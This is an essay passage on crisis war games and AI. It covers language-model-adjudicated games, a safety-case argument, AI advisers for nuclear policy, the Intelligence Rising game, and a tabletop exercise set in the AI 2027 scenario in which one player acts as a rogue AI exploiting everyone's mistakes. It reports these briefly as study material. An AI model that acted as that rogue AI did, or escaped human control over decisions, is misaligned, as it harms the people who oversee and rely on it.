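Thomas Schelling valued games for the unforeseen moves they produce, which a model cannot supply when it picks from 27 or 30 prepared options. Players who write their own moves can be more inventive, but the game then needs an adjudicator, often another model, to determine what happens next.

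In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns about crisis games in which language models determine both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the game. He argues that no such game should influence military plans or policy without a safety case, a documented argument that using it is safe. Until then, he would use the games to test AI systems that might advise decision-makers. This avoids the hardest problem, getting a model to resemble a foreign leader, because the researcher is studying the model itself.

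Governments and companies are already exploring AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies, on how people and conversational AI can work together. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents nuclear policy questions for testing current models. Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions and reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of those decisions.

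### People playing out the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about AI in which people make the decisions. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it stricter rules the following year. Players represent countries such as China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. In one version, each side has points for budget, hard and soft power, and research talent. Every turn, it assigns its talent to research and takes two other actions, whose results the game master decides. The research unlocks scientific papers on a shared board, and the papers make new products possible.

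The game *Intelligence Rising* lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI, according to a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place. It comes in five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They report that races to develop AI were destabilising, and that players often made international agreements but found them hard to sustain. These findings are plausible for real AI development, but the rules may have encouraged them, because a board full of technologies to unlock gives players a reason to race, much as Payne's formula gives them a reason to escalate.

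The forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human abilities, also used tabletop exercises. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of an exercise set in that scenario. About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, a third the entire AI safety community, and the writer a rogue AI.

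The player of the rogue AI is the closest thing to a red team in this exercise, because that player looks for ways to exploit everybody else's mistakes. Ulrich Liss and the RAND players who took the Soviet side could study real opponents, but this player has to invent one, because nobody has encountered a rogue AI of the kind in the scenario. The exercise changed the writer's mind, as the Sigma games changed the minds of some officials, but that does not make the forecast more likely to be right.

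### The link with RAND

Some of the people who built games for AI models knew the Cold War games well. The papers by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues both cite John Emery's study of the RAND games of the 1950s. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both papers, and Jacob Ganz, who worked on the Lamparth paper, wrote a history of the Sigma games.

It is harder to show that Rivera and colleagues borrowed a procedure. They credit general works on war gaming for the design of their game. Its fixed list of actions and fixed effects make it look more like the game of RAND's mathematicians than the political game that replaced it. They also cite Emery as evidence that computer models escalate more than people do. But in the mathematicians' 1954 game, people chose the moves and only the rules were mechanical, so it is a weak precedent for a game in which a machine chooses the moves.

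Payne named his simulation after Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who described escalation as a ladder, and he relies heavily on Schelling's theories. He cites no RAND or Pentagon game, so the documented influence on his work is the strategists' ideas.

Intelligence Rising is linked to AI red teaming through Shahar Avin, who helped create the game and helped lead the writing of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper recommended red teaming to AI developers in the year the game began.
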